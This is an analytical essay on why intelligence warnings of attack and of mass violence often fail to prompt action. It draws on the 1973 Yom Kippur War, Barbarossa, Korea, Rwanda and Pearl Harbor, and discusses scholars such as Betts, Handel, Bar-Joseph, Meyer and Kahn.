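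After the 1973 war, Israeli reformers proposed an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central evaluation unit. Betts matched each proposal with an American equivalent, but American intelligence had also mostly failed to predict the attack, as an official Department of Defense history acknowledges. The American failure is weaker evidence against the reforms than it seems, because it partly repeated Israel's mistake. The CIA relied mostly on Israeli estimates of the likelihood of war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*.

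Betts also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Colleagues came to him every year with predictions of war, and he always told them they were wrong. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 96 per cent of the time, but his advice would have been disastrous in 1914 and 1939. Anyone who judges forecasters by how often they are right will rate him above the colleagues who predicted war.

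### Why leaders hold back

Mobilisation is expensive and may also provoke the enemy, a risk that can more than double the probability of attack needed to justify mobilising. In the earlier example, responding cost 1, an attack on an unready country caused a loss of 20, and readiness halved that loss, so the threshold was 10 per cent. If mobilisation also has a one-in-five chance of starting a war when no attack is coming, at a loss of 10, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. A leader who exaggerates the risk of provocation will therefore fail to act on quite strong warnings and believe that he is being prudent.

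Alerts that pass without an attack also make people less responsive to the next one. Wirtz, in *Theory of Surprise*, calls this the "cry-wolf syndrome". Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose an intelligence chief puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and watches for a sign that comes before 80 per cent of attacks. When no attack is coming, the sign appears either 10 per cent or 40 per cent of the time, and he thinks the two rates equally likely. When the sign first appears, he should raise his estimate to 26 per cent. If no attack follows, the 40 per cent rate becomes more likely, so the next time the sign appears in similar circumstances, he should raise his estimate only to 21 per cent. More false alarms would bring that figure down towards 18 per cent, but not below it, because even at the 40 per cent rate the sign is twice as common before an attack as at other times.

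Experience justifies giving a warning sign less weight, but not ignoring it. If the alert deterred the enemy, experience does not justify giving the sign less weight either, because the sign was right.

Leaders, like analysts, fit reports to a theory of what the enemy wants. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* points out that it is easier to find another explanation for a report that doesn't fit than to give up the theory. Each explanation may be reasonable by itself, but leaders who explain away every report as it arrives never consider the reports together, so many warnings have no more effect on them than one.

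Finally, leaders put off the decision until they are certain. Waiting is safe only if they become certain while there is still time to prepare, and the enemy has a strong reason to prevent that.

### Handel's paradoxes

Michael Handel's early study of the 1973 war, *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), presents several of these difficulties as paradoxes. It begins with the point that more information does not necessarily bring a corresponding gain in foresight. Another paradox is that a successful warning looks like a false alarm if the response prevents the attack, so analysts may lose their reputation over a warning that was correct. The political scientist Avi Shlaim, whom Betts quotes, wrote that in such cases "successes may be indistinguishable from failures".

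Handel's best-known paradox is that with a reckless attack, "the greater the risk, the less likely it seems", which makes the attack less risky because the victim is not ready for it. Suppose a raid has a 10 per cent chance of success against an alert defender and 70 per cent against an unready one, and the attacker will try it if the odds are better than even. A defender who works out the 10 per cent figure may conclude that nobody would attempt the raid, and relax. That raises the chance of success to 70 per cent, so the attacker goes ahead.

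Wirtz supplies some causal steps that he thinks Handel left out. An enemy who does not know he is in a fight cannot fight back, so surprise lets an attacker attempt things that would normally be beyond his strength. This attracts weaker countries more than stronger ones, which can usually win by slower and safer methods. The stronger side judges its enemy's plans by what the enemy could do against an alert opponent, and so finds them absurd.

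An enemy sometimes acts on an absurd plan. Before the Tet offensive of 1968, most American analysts dismissed reports that the Vietnamese communists hoped to set off a popular revolt in the South. The analysts were right that the population would not rise, but the communists attacked anyway. An intelligence officer may therefore have the difficult task of persuading his superiors that the enemy is about to make a serious mistake.

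Handel's paradox explains well why victims neglect bold plans, but it does little to help them choose which ones to prepare for, because a country's enemies could attempt many reckless plans and will attempt very few. Handel was pessimistic about preventing surprise and hoped mainly that governments could reduce the damage.

The historical record seems to support him. Gat's *Strategic Surprise* (2024), written after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, holds that every attempt at strategic surprise in the twentieth century succeeded. That count probably overstates how often attackers succeed. A government that sees its intended victim mobilise can cancel the operation and call it an exercise, and historians may then have no attempt to count.

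### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land they had lost in the war of 1967. Egypt crossed the Suez Canal into the Sinai Peninsula, and Syria advanced into the Golan Heights. Israel eventually won, but about 2,600 of its soldiers died. Reservists made up three-quarters of the army, and it took 24 hours to call them all up. Until they arrived, the regular troops were badly outnumbered. CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a summary and translation of Israeli documents, puts the forces on the Golan Heights at 177 Israeli tanks against 1,400 Syrian ones.

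The Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, blamed the surprise mainly on military intelligence. Its partial report, published in English as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, criticised intelligence officers' "obdurate adherence" to a theory that Israelis call the concept. The theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force on its own airfields, and that Syria would not launch a full-scale attack without Egypt. The director of military intelligence, Major General Eli Zeira, had also assured the army that he could warn of a full-scale war in time for an orderly call-up of the reserves.

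Israeli analysts had based the concept on reliable sources, and for several years Egypt's behaviour seemed to confirm it. But during 1972 the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, stopped waiting for long-range aircraft and missiles. He decided instead on a limited war in which his army would seize a strip of Sinai under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles and so force negotiations over the rest. Israeli intelligence knew a good deal about the Egyptian army's equipment and readiness, but interpreted this information as if Sadat were still waiting for the long-range weapons.

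#### The spring alert

In the spring of 1973, reports suggested that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared for war under an alert named Blue-White, which included a partial mobilisation of reserves. Zeira thought an attack unlikely, and none came.

Handel told Betts in 1977 that Elazar had lost credibility by being wrong in the May alert, and that Elazar had complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Israeli commanders had thought war more likely in May than they did in October, when it was about to happen.

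Israelis have usually assumed that Egypt and Syria meant to attack that spring and that the mobilisation deterred them. If so, Elazar was right and lost influence because his response had worked. Gelber (2013) disputes the assumption, using Egyptian memoirs and Israeli government records from the time. If Gelber is correct, Zeira judged soundly in May and had some reason to trust himself in October. Zeira's reputation improved in both cases, and nobody in Israel that summer could be sure which account was true.

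#### The last warnings

In late September King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited Israel to see the prime minister, Golda Meir. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, he told her that the Syrian army was already in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would cooperate. Meir telephoned Dayan around midnight to tell him. Dayan accepted military intelligence's view that there was no danger of war.

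Egypt's army began what looked like a large exercise on 1 October. Israeli military intelligence thought it was one, and that the Syrians were making a show of force because Israel had shot down several of their aircraft in September. An exercise alone would explain the troops, the equipment and the radio traffic, but not why the Soviet Union was hurriedly flying out its advisers' families, as Israeli listeners learned on the night of 4 October. Zeira later testified that this had troubled him. The Times of Israel reports that he still told the General Staff on 5 October that the chance of war was "lower than low".

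Elazar nevertheless put the regular army on high alert that day and reinforced both fronts. In INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (2019), Shmuel Even credits him with a clear approach to risk, because he acted on a threat that his intelligence chief thought very unlikely. According to Even, however, both Elazar and Dayan underestimated the danger that the regular army would not hold until the reserves arrived. Their response was too small partly because they misjudged how much they could lose, which is a different error from misjudging the chance of war.

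The decisive warning came from Ashraf Marwan, who was secretly working for Israel. He was an adviser to Sadat and a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan met Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London that night. Meir's military secretary woke her at 3.50 a.m. with Zamir's report that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. According to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Marwan put the chance at 99 per cent because Sadat might still change his mind.

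#### A late mobilisation

Meir met her ministers and generals at 8.05 a.m. The minutes, which CIE translates, show that they still disagreed after Marwan's report. Zeira still doubted that Sadat would attack. Elazar wanted to call up 200,000 reservists at once. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, with the rest to follow if matters got worse, because he thought the world would take a larger call-up to mean Israel was starting a war. Elazar thought people would say so anyway. "It is better that they will say so, as long as we win," he replied. Meir decided in Elazar's favour.

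Elazar also asked for a pre-emptive air strike on Syria, which Dayan opposed and Meir refused. Meir believed the warning by then, but she expected Israel to need American weapons and diplomatic support, and she thought striking first would put too much of that support at risk. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised Israel never to let itself be accused of starting a war. Tsoref notes in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that Meir regretted the decision the next day, when the fighting was at its worst.

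The call-up began at about nine in the morning. The first reservists were only just reaching their bases when the attack came at about two in the afternoon, some four hours earlier than ministers expected. Dayan said on television that evening that Israel had not mobilised its reserves before it was certain of war. But Israel became certain ten hours before the attack, and a full mobilisation took 24 hours. JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War* reports that Elazar later admitted that a call-up one or two days earlier would have reduced the casualties.

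All four reasons for holding back therefore had some effect in 1973, but the case does not quite fit Betts's thesis if his "leaders" are politicians. Meir and Dayan had heard plenty of warnings, but the man responsible for interpreting them advised them not to worry. The Agranat Commission blamed the military command and praised Meir's conduct. Its praise does not settle the matter, because the commission had deliberately avoided the question of ministers' responsibility. Many Israelis were outraged that the politicians had escaped blame, and Meir resigned.

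### Barbarossa and Korea

Joseph Stalin is a better example of a political leader who refused to believe his own intelligence reports. He received many warnings before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 (Operation Barbarossa). He wanted to delay the war until he had modernised his forces, and, as Betts emphasises, he believed that he could avoid an attack by not taking "provocative" defensive measures. He also suspected that the warnings were a British plot to draw him into the war. He was almost impossible to warn because he took each new report as more evidence of the plot. His purges had removed many senior officers, and their inexperienced successors were afraid to contradict him.

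Before North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, American intelligence had paid little attention to the region and collected little information about it. The CIA noticed the North's military build-up but interpreted it as a reaction to the South's growing strength. The invasion surprised most American analysts. Betts counts Korea among the cases of missed warning, but the evidence of warning in June 1950 was thin. This case is easier to explain on the view of Levite, who disagrees with Betts.

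By the autumn the Americans had much better evidence. General Douglas MacArthur, who had just won a major victory with his landing at Inchon, was advancing north towards the Chinese border. His intelligence chief, Major General Charles Willoughby, insisted that the Chinese soldiers whom American troops had captured were North Koreans. When it became clear that whole Chinese units were in the country, he said they were volunteers. Officials in Washington were reluctant to restrain MacArthur because they feared the political consequences. In November the Chinese routed his overextended forces and drove them back south.

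Willoughby and Zeira failed in opposite ways. Willoughby adjusted his assessments to suit his commander's policy, according to INSS's *Sudden Attack*, while Zeira held to his own theory and persuaded his superiors to rely on it. Making intelligence chiefs more independent might have helped in Korea, but Zeira was already too independent.

### The case against particular officials

The political scientists Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott think Betts and Handel are too forgiving. In *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), they argue that the failure of 1973 was avoidable and that particular people caused it. They emphasise narcissism and a strong need for "cognitive closure", meaning a wish to settle a question quickly and not reopen it.

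Bar-Joseph argues against explaining these failures by noise in *Roundtable 10-15* (Jervis, Dahl and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of the book with the authors' replies. Stalin and his general Georgy Zhukov faced much the same mixture of signals and noise in 1941 but reached different conclusions. So did Zeira and Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, in 1973. His point is that noise cannot explain why two people exposed to it disagreed. The argument is persuasive on that point, but more noise could still increase the number of people who reach the wrong conclusion.

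#### The devices in Egypt

Bar-Joseph's strongest evidence concerns Israel's "special means of collection", secret listening devices inside Egypt. They could pick up conversations in rooms as well as telephone and cable traffic, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014). Meir and Dayan counted on them to reveal any plan of attack. After one device fell into Egyptian hands a few months before the war, officials restricted the use of the others, and only Zeira could authorise switching them on.

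Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show* reports declassified testimony to the Agranat Commission, which shows that Menachem Digli, who headed intelligence collection, repeatedly asked Zeira for permission to activate the devices and that Zeira refused. Zeira worried that using them would expose them. Several days before the war, Elazar asked whether the devices were on, and Zeira let him believe that they were. Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The "Special Means of Collection"*, considers this the missing link between Israel's wealth of information and its failure to mobilise. Leaders who thought the devices were working took the lack of warning from them as good evidence that Egypt was not about to attack.

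Zeira also withheld, or at least failed to pass on, the views of his own analysts. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in his research division thought that war was certain or highly likely, but no political or military leader outside the directorate knew this.

Historians still dispute how much of this was deliberate. Bar-Joseph accuses Zeira of knowingly misleading Elazar and Dayan. Raz, in *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, treats Zeira's intentions as a question to investigate, and his title suggests that Dayan was also involved. Raz also asks how likely the devices were to give a warning that could have prevented the surprise. They may not have given one, since they picked up nothing unusual when Zeira did allow their use for a few hours several days before the war.

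#### What the archives support

The records of 6 October mostly support Bar-Joseph and McDermott about Meir. Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War, October 1973* reports that Zamir's telegram changed the official estimate from "low probability" to near certainty. Within hours, Meir ordered the larger mobilisation against Dayan's advice. It is reasonable to think she would have acted a day earlier if Zeira had told her what his analysts believed and that the devices were off.

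The same records also partly support Betts. Even with a warning that its source rated as 99 per cent certain, Dayan wanted to call up only about a quarter as many reservists as Elazar did, for the political reasons Betts would expect. Ministers had also trusted in a guaranteed warning since before the deception over the devices. Israel had built its defence on the promise of a day's notice, which nobody could honestly have given because Sadat could start or cancel the war at the last minute.

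Bar-Joseph and McDermott's broader psychological theory is less convincing than their account of Zeira. They test it by pairing each surprise with a later episode in the same war to see whether leaders learned from failure. The idea is good because most research on intelligence looks only at failures, so it cannot show what successful leaders did differently. In October 1941, for example, Stalin accepted intelligence that Japan would not attack Siberia and moved troops west in time to defend Moscow. In October 1973, six days into the war, Israeli leaders listened to a Mossad report of a new Egyptian offensive and were ready to defeat it.

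But the pairs are not very well matched. Jeffrey Friedman, one of the reviewers in Jervis and colleagues' roundtable, points out that it is easier to dismiss signs of an attack in peacetime than during a war, when intelligence services also have more resources and more attention from leaders. Joshua Rovner, another reviewer, objects that the theory can be adjusted to fit each result. If Stalin had failed again in October 1941, Bar-Joseph and McDermott could have blamed his narcissism. Because he didn't, they have to add that he had become afraid of making another hasty mistake, since he was presumably as narcissistic as he had been in June.

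The two sides also mean different things by calling a failure inevitable or avoidable. Suppose a government faces twenty crises, with a 10 per cent chance of serious failure in each. It could probably have avoided any particular failure with different people in charge, yet it has an 88 per cent chance of failing at least once. Betts is mainly concerned with the whole series, whereas Bar-Joseph and McDermott are explaining individual disasters.

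Betts agrees with Bar-Joseph and McDermott that reorganising intelligence agencies after each failure does little good. Bar-Joseph and McDermott would rather select and train officials for openness to contrary evidence, and they urge citizens to elect leaders with the same quality. An intelligence service can test its recruits for this openness, but not the politicians it serves. Betts put more weight on defence planning, and wanted the United States and its allies to make sure their existing forces could get into action when needed.

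## Why early warning of conflicts rarely brings preventive action

A government warned of a civil war or massacre in another country, unlike one warned of an attack on itself, can usually stay out, and the people in danger are not its voters. Preventive diplomacy is the attempt by outsiders to keep a dispute from turning violent, for example by mediating, offering aid or sending peacekeepers. It failed in the former Yugoslavia, Somalia and Rwanda in the early 1990s, and many people who worked on those crises believed outsiders had ample warning of all three.

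George and Holl (1997) named this pattern in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Alexander George, a political scientist, had analysed Kennedy's alternatives in the Cuban crisis, and Jane Holl directed the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. Later writers usually call the problem the warning-response gap. Scholars of civil war use the term loosely for any case in which someone forecast mass violence and outsiders did little about it.

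### George and Holl on why leaders hesitate

Specialists disagreed about what preventive diplomacy should include, but George and Holl found that they agreed it had little chance of success without early warning. Early warnings are also the easiest to discount, because the signs are ambiguous while a dispute is in its early stages and a leader can reasonably expect better evidence later. By the time the evidence is good, both sides may have armed themselves and stopped listening to mediators.

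A leader may also doubt that anything would help. A commander knows roughly how much dispersing aircraft helps, but nobody can say with much confidence what share of a civil war's harm a mediator would avert. That share is e in the formula for the action threshold, C/(eL). A leader who thinks e is close to zero can accept that war is likely and still decline to act.

Leaders hear about many crises at once, most of which will not become wars. George and Holl thought the number of crises made leaders passive, so that they waited to see which would escalate. Scarce resources justify some of this waiting. Suppose a mediation team costs 1 and would avert a fifth of a loss of 100. Sending it is then worthwhile if the probability of war is above 5 per cent. If the government has only one team, and it is already averting an expected loss of 3 elsewhere, moving it gives up that benefit and raises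 the threshold to 15 per cent. But scarcity does not justify leaving the team at home. The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention* (Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues, 2022), suggests a less rational cause that he calls pseudoinefficacy, in which people become less willing to help those they can reach when they think of those they cannot.

Taking a warning seriously also forces unwelcome choices. A president who accepts that a massacre is coming must either commit resources to a response or decide to let it happen, and may later have to defend that decision. Asking for further analysis is more comfortable. US officials remained reluctant to face this choice in 1994 even after the killing in Rwanda had begun. A US Defense Department discussion paper of 1 May advised care over the word "genocide" because a formal finding could commit the government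 to "do something".

George and Holl therefore wanted officials to link warning to a list of useful responses that do not require high confidence. Officials could, for example, send an envoy, collect more information or update an evacuation plan. These are prearranged responses in the sense used for Pearl Harbor.

The list helps less than it seems to if the cheap measures also prevent little harm. An envoy who costs a tenth as much as the mediation team and averts a tenth as much harm leaves the threshold at 5 per cent. Such measures are most valuable when they improve the next decision, by providing better evidence or removing an obstacle to a stronger response. Proctor (2025), reviewing *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, describes an example from outside civil war, in which general warnings that hostile states might buy sensitive companies led to a new legal framework. When a firm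 with Russian connections later tried to buy the Norwegian company Bergen Engines, the government could use that framework to act on specific warnings about the sale.

### Warning as an attempt to persuade

Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, doubted the common claim that leaders disregard plentiful and excellent warnings. He was puzzled that leaders could completely ignore such good advice, and suspected that scholars had exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is to know whom to believe (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019).

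Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto set out the results in *Warning about War* (2019), which compares how the United States, Britain, Germany, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe handled warnings of conflict in Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. The project behind the book also covered Estonia, Kosovo and Macedonia, according to Duck of Minerva's *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011). Its researchers interviewed officials responsible for responding and analysed reports by journalists and non-governmental organisations.

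*A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade a particular recipient. It distinguishes three kinds of claim that a warning may contain: what is likely to happen (knowledge), why the recipient should care (relevance), and what the recipient could do (action). A minister might accept that a massacre is likely and still think it is not his concern. Meyer et al. therefore measure a warning's effect by degrees, from attention to a change of attitude to action, and do not count every unprevented war as a failed warning.

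Meyer (2020) writes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* that the most effective warners have usually met the decision-maker before and have a good record of earlier analysis. They share the decision-maker's broad political outlook, know what worries him, and will take some professional risk to be heard. One of the most successful warnings the researchers found went beyond humanitarian suffering to point out that the conflict would matter to evangelical Christians at home and might cost the leader votes. In 2004 Mukesh Kapila, a senior UN official in Sudan, risked his career by warning about Darfur on BBC radio.

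De Franco, in her essay for Zapata and colleagues' collection, points out that a warning can come too early to be useful to someone already busy with current crises. A recent shock can make officials readier to act. Meyer thinks fresh memories of the war in Kosovo had this effect on the officials who dealt with Macedonia in 2001.

Meyer also advises warners to recommend something the recipient can do today. This advice creates a dilemma when the measure that would work is politically unthinkable, because an expert who proposes it loses credibility.

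The theory explains which people leaders listen to, but these are not always the people they should listen to. Willoughby had MacArthur's trust and shared his outlook, and he was disastrously wrong about the Chinese. A leader who listened only to people with the qualities Meyer describes would hear mostly from people who already agreed with him. The book's four main cases also ended in serious violence, so we can learn little from them about persuasive warnings of wars that never came. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie, who edited the collection that Proctor reviews, raise a different objection. They treat warning as the shared work of intelligence services and policymakers, and imply that the duty to persuade has limits. An official who has received a clear warning should bear some of the blame for failing to weigh it.

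### Rwanda and the problem of counting warnings

Rwanda is the hardest case for this theory because it is the standard example of leaders who knew and did nothing. In October 1990 rebels, mostly exiles from the Tutsi minority, invaded from Uganda. The government and the rebels signed a peace agreement in 1993, and a small UN force under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire oversaw it. After the president died in an attack on his plane on 6 April 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of more than 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days.

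Historians can assemble an alarming series of documents from before April 1994. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Warnings of Catastrophe* reproduces a cable of 24 October 1990 from the French ambassador, Georges Martres. He thought an attempt to restore a Tutsi-dominated regime could lead to the "physical elimination" of the Tutsi, whose number he put at 500,000 to 700,000. Good Authority's *What did the Clinton administration know about Rwanda?* mentions an American embassy cable of August 1992 about possible ethnic violence. Such lists usually also include a 1992 report by Belgium's ambassador and Dallaire's cable to New York of 11 January 1994.

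The book's chapter on Rwanda, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), tests this record by separating indications from warnings. An indication is a sign from which somebody could have inferred the danger, while a warning explicitly states that inference to someone. By that standard, most of the sources earlier writers cited contained no warning, and together the sources gave a more ambiguous picture than those writers claimed. The chapter attributes the inflated record partly to hindsight bias.

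The documents make this believable. Martres made a conditional prediction three and a half years before the genocide. A reader in Paris could have taken it as a reason to help the government defeat the rebels, and supporters of that government later did much of the killing. Rawson, who headed the American embassy in 1994, recalls in *Predicting and Preventing Intrastate Violence* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2019) that the embassy did warn of massive political violence, but "more out of intuition than from any hard data", and did not foresee the scale. Rwanda had already suffered a civil war and several massacres, and tens of thousands of people had died in neighbouring Burundi in late 1993. A warning of "violence" was therefore correct but did little to distinguish genocide from a return to war.

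Dallaire's cable is much harder to dismiss. An informant who had been ordered to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, had told Dallaire he suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize a weapons cache the man had described, though he admitted that it might be a trap. The cable therefore contained both a knowledge claim and an action claim. His superiors in New York forbade the raid and told him to inform Rwanda's president and the Belgian, French and American ambassadors.

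Retellings have exaggerated even Dallaire's cable. *Early Warning*, an encyclopedia article, says the UN refused to let him confiscate 500,000 machetes, but the cable described a cache of at least 135 firearms.

The chapter's finding applies to most of the record, but some warnings were real. Papers that Human Rights Watch released thirty years after the Rwandan genocide show that the historian Alison Des Forges tried to raise the alarm before it began. In January 1994 the organisation also published a 64-page report on arms deliveries to Rwanda.

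Counting explicit warnings can mislead because officials who expect a refusal may soften a warning or not send it. Vague cables can therefore result from unreceptive leaders as well as cause inaction. UN staff in New York restrained Dallaire largely because they sensed that the major powers, especially the United States, did not want another risky mission. Eighteen American soldiers had died in Mogadishu, Somalia, three months earlier. De Franco herself notes that a legalistic office culture can discourage the bold statement that a warning of genocide requires. So the scarcity of clear warnings does less to excuse leaders than the chapter implies.

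The theory also cannot explain much of what happened after 6 April. Some confusion was genuine in the first weeks, because many foreign reports described the massacres as part of a renewed civil war. But by 21 April, when the Security Council voted to withdraw most of the UN force, its members knew that large numbers of civilians were dying.

### Forecasts without a trigger

Modern forecasting systems avoid some of the trouble over Rwanda because they publish dated estimates that nobody can improve in hindsight. In the same collection, the political scientist Håvard Hegre describes two of them. The Early Warning Project, which the Holocaust museum runs with Dartmouth College, forecasts new mass killings of more than 1,000 people over the next two years. The Violence Early-Warning System, when Hegre wrote, estimated whether at least 25 people would die in a given country in a given month.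 He prefers to predict the number of deaths each month. A cut-off of 1,000 deaths a year grouped Mali and Burkina Faso in 2020 with much calmer countries, although both had substantial fighting.

Early warning systems have brought little preventive action. *Warning Without Response*, an analysis by Monnier, Benett and colleagues for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, counts more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, a third more than ten years earlier. It describes donors who ask for more data and certainty before they act, agencies with unclear mandates, and officials who are not rewarded for cooperating across departments. Few institutions have agreed on what level of risk should trigger a response. Some have no staff or money in place to respond quickly. Forecasts can also detect rising violence without identifying its cause, which leaves officials unsure what to do.

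Persuasion theory would predict much of this. A risk score is a claim about what may happen, with no claim about why it matters to the recipient or what to do about it, and no trusted colleague to vouch for it. Better forecasts alone would not change that, so Monnier and colleagues ask for clear thresholds for action, shared procedures between agencies and flexible multi-year funding.

They also argue that prevention pays, citing a 2024 International Monetary Fund paper that put the return on each dollar at $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. Taken at face value, the lower figure means that prevention would still pay for itself if the risk of war were 26 times smaller. Reasonable caution could hardly explain passing up a return that large. A more likely explanation is that the costs and benefits fall on different people. A foreign donor pays this year, while much of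 the benefit goes to citizens of another country who will never know they escaped a war. In the donor's own accounting, L is therefore small and the threshold is high.

### Is "political will" an explanation?

People who study these failures often conclude that leaders lacked political will. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, think the literature relies too heavily on this explanation. As writers commonly use it, the explanation is circular, because their evidence that leaders lacked the will is that the leaders did not act.

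The phrase can explain inaction if there is evidence for it besides the inaction itself. The Defense Department's paper of May 1994 is such evidence, because an official recorded a reason for avoiding a finding of genocide while the government was still deciding what to do. So is Victor Okorie's account, in Zapata and colleagues' collection, of a British team sent to assess the Nigerian civil war of the late 1960s. He writes that its members stayed in Lagos and wrote their report without visiting the Igbo region where people were starving. If he is right, a clearer warning would not have helped, because the British government had an interest in not finding out.

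In *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) name six main influences on whether a warning is persuasive, including the difficulty of the diagnosis, the credibility of the warners, competition for attention, existing policy biases and the recipient's political stake in the country. An observer could check most of these, and the institutional causes that Monnier and colleagues propose, before anyone knew whether the war would come.

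| Proposed cause | What an observer could check beforehand | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear warning | Whether a dated document tells a particular recipient what to expect, why it matters and what to do | Secrecy may hide the document for decades |
| Warner without standing or access | The warner's post, past meetings and earlier forecasts | Trust is partly private |
| Ambiguous evidence | How often similar signs appeared without mass killing | Few comparable cases |
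| Crowded agenda | Other crises before the same officials that month | Attention is hard to measure |
| Existing policy bias | Public commitments, and the past cases officials cite | Its effect on a judgement shows mainly in private papers |
| No ready response | Written thresholds, legal mandates, money and staff | A plan on paper may not work |
| Lack of political will | Costs that officials name before deciding, and cheap measures they refuse | Easy to infer from inaction afterwards |

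The lack of a ready response is the easiest of these causes to identify in advance. If an agency has a forecasting system but no agreed threshold, budget or staff for acting on its forecasts, an outsider who knows nothing about the leader's character can still predict that the next warning will achieve little.

George and Holl's list of low-confidence responses could also help identify leaders who are unwilling to act. A leader who refuses an expensive intervention may simply doubt the evidence. If he also refuses measures that might do some good at almost no expense or risk, doubt about the evidence is a weak explanation. Dallaire's raid doesn't quite fit this test, because peacekeepers could have died and his superiors thought it exceeded his mandate.

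## The view that the decisive information was missing

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, thought the government had no good evidence to use before Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter and Betts both assume that it did, though they disagree about why the warnings had so little effect. In his 1991 article *Why Weren't We Warned?*, republished by HistoryNet, Kahn quotes Wohlstetter's claim that the trouble was "a plethora of irrelevant" material and replies that "there were no true signals".

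### What the codebreakers could not have read

Kahn notes that Japan never told its ambassadors in Washington, or any other diplomat or consul, about the plan, and sent the strike force no radio message that mentioned Pearl Harbor, so codebreakers had no such messages to read. The Americans recovered all but 2 or 3 per cent of the keys for Purple, Japan's best diplomatic cipher, and solved most of its messages within hours, so they had little left to find there. Military plans were more likely to appear in the Japanese navy's operational code, JN-25b, but by December 1941 the Americans could understand only 10 to 15 per cent of each message in it.

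Some of the evidence also looked ordinary at the time. Of the intercepts about ship movements between 1 August and 6 December, 59 concerned the Philippines and only 20 concerned Hawaii. The Japanese carriers had already dropped out of radio traffic in February and July 1941. American listeners guessed correctly both times that the carriers were staying near Japan, but the same guess in December was wrong.

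Still, "no true signals" is too strong. Kahn is looking for something close to a statement that Japan would attack Pearl Harbor, but weaker evidence can also raise the probability of an attack, as Tokyo's request for a plan of the harbour did, even though officials had an innocent explanation for it. Erik Dahl, a later writer who broadly agrees with Kahn, counts several tactical warnings around Hawaii, according to E-International Relations. A lack of clear signals also doesn't settle whether the commanders should have done more. Under Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, little more than radio silence is enough to justify an alert at Oahu, because they assume an alert has very little downside.

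Kahn is more convincing about the danger of having one superb source. He describes senior officials as almost addicted to MAGIC, and thinks its speed and apparent completeness led them to believe they were learning all of Japan's secrets. In the earlier example, officials who trusted their collection to catch a sign of 80 per cent of attacks cut their estimate of the chance of attack from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent when they saw no sign. If the collection really catches a sign of only 20 per cent, the right estimate is about 0.8 per cent, four times as high.

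The United States might have learned more from intercept operators in its Tokyo embassy, a spy high in the Japanese government, or regular reconnaissance flights over Japan. Kahn thought none of these would have been easy, and that the Americans might have missed the plan even with them.

### The comparison with Midway

Kahn studied a single failure, so he could not show that better information would have made a difference. Ariel Levite, an Israeli political scientist, had tried to show this in *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987) by comparing Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The same two navies faced each other, and many of the same Americans worked on the same family of codes. If prejudice, rivalry and wishful thinking were enough to cause the surprise at Pearl Harbor, they ought to have caused another at Midway six months later.

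Japan planned to seize Midway, a small American atoll north-west of Hawaii, and to destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. According to Station HYPO's *The Battle of Midway* (2025), Rochefort's unit could still read only a small portion of the messages it intercepted. By the spring, however, it was issuing daily assessments, which indicated that Japan was preparing something large in the central Pacific and the Aleutian Islands. After reconstructing the grid the Japanese used on their maps of the Pacific, analysts concluded that the target, "AF", was Midway. To check, the Americans had Midway's garrison announce by uncoded radio that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon reported that AF was short of water.

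Codebreaking officers in Washington disagreed with Rochefort's team, and Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, had to choose whom to believe. Safford's *The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (2020), published long after his death, gives the argument for preparing for an attack on 3 June. If no attack came, "we may look silly", but the ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If an attack came and the fleet was not ready, the navy would suffer a second Pearl Harbor. Nimitz sided with Rochefort. He recalled a carrier force from the South Pacific, hurried the repairs to the carrier *Yorktown*, and had both at sea near Midway by 2 June. American pilots then sank four Japanese carriers. Safford was partly defending Rochefort, whom the navy later removed from his post, so he may be unfair to the officers in Washington.

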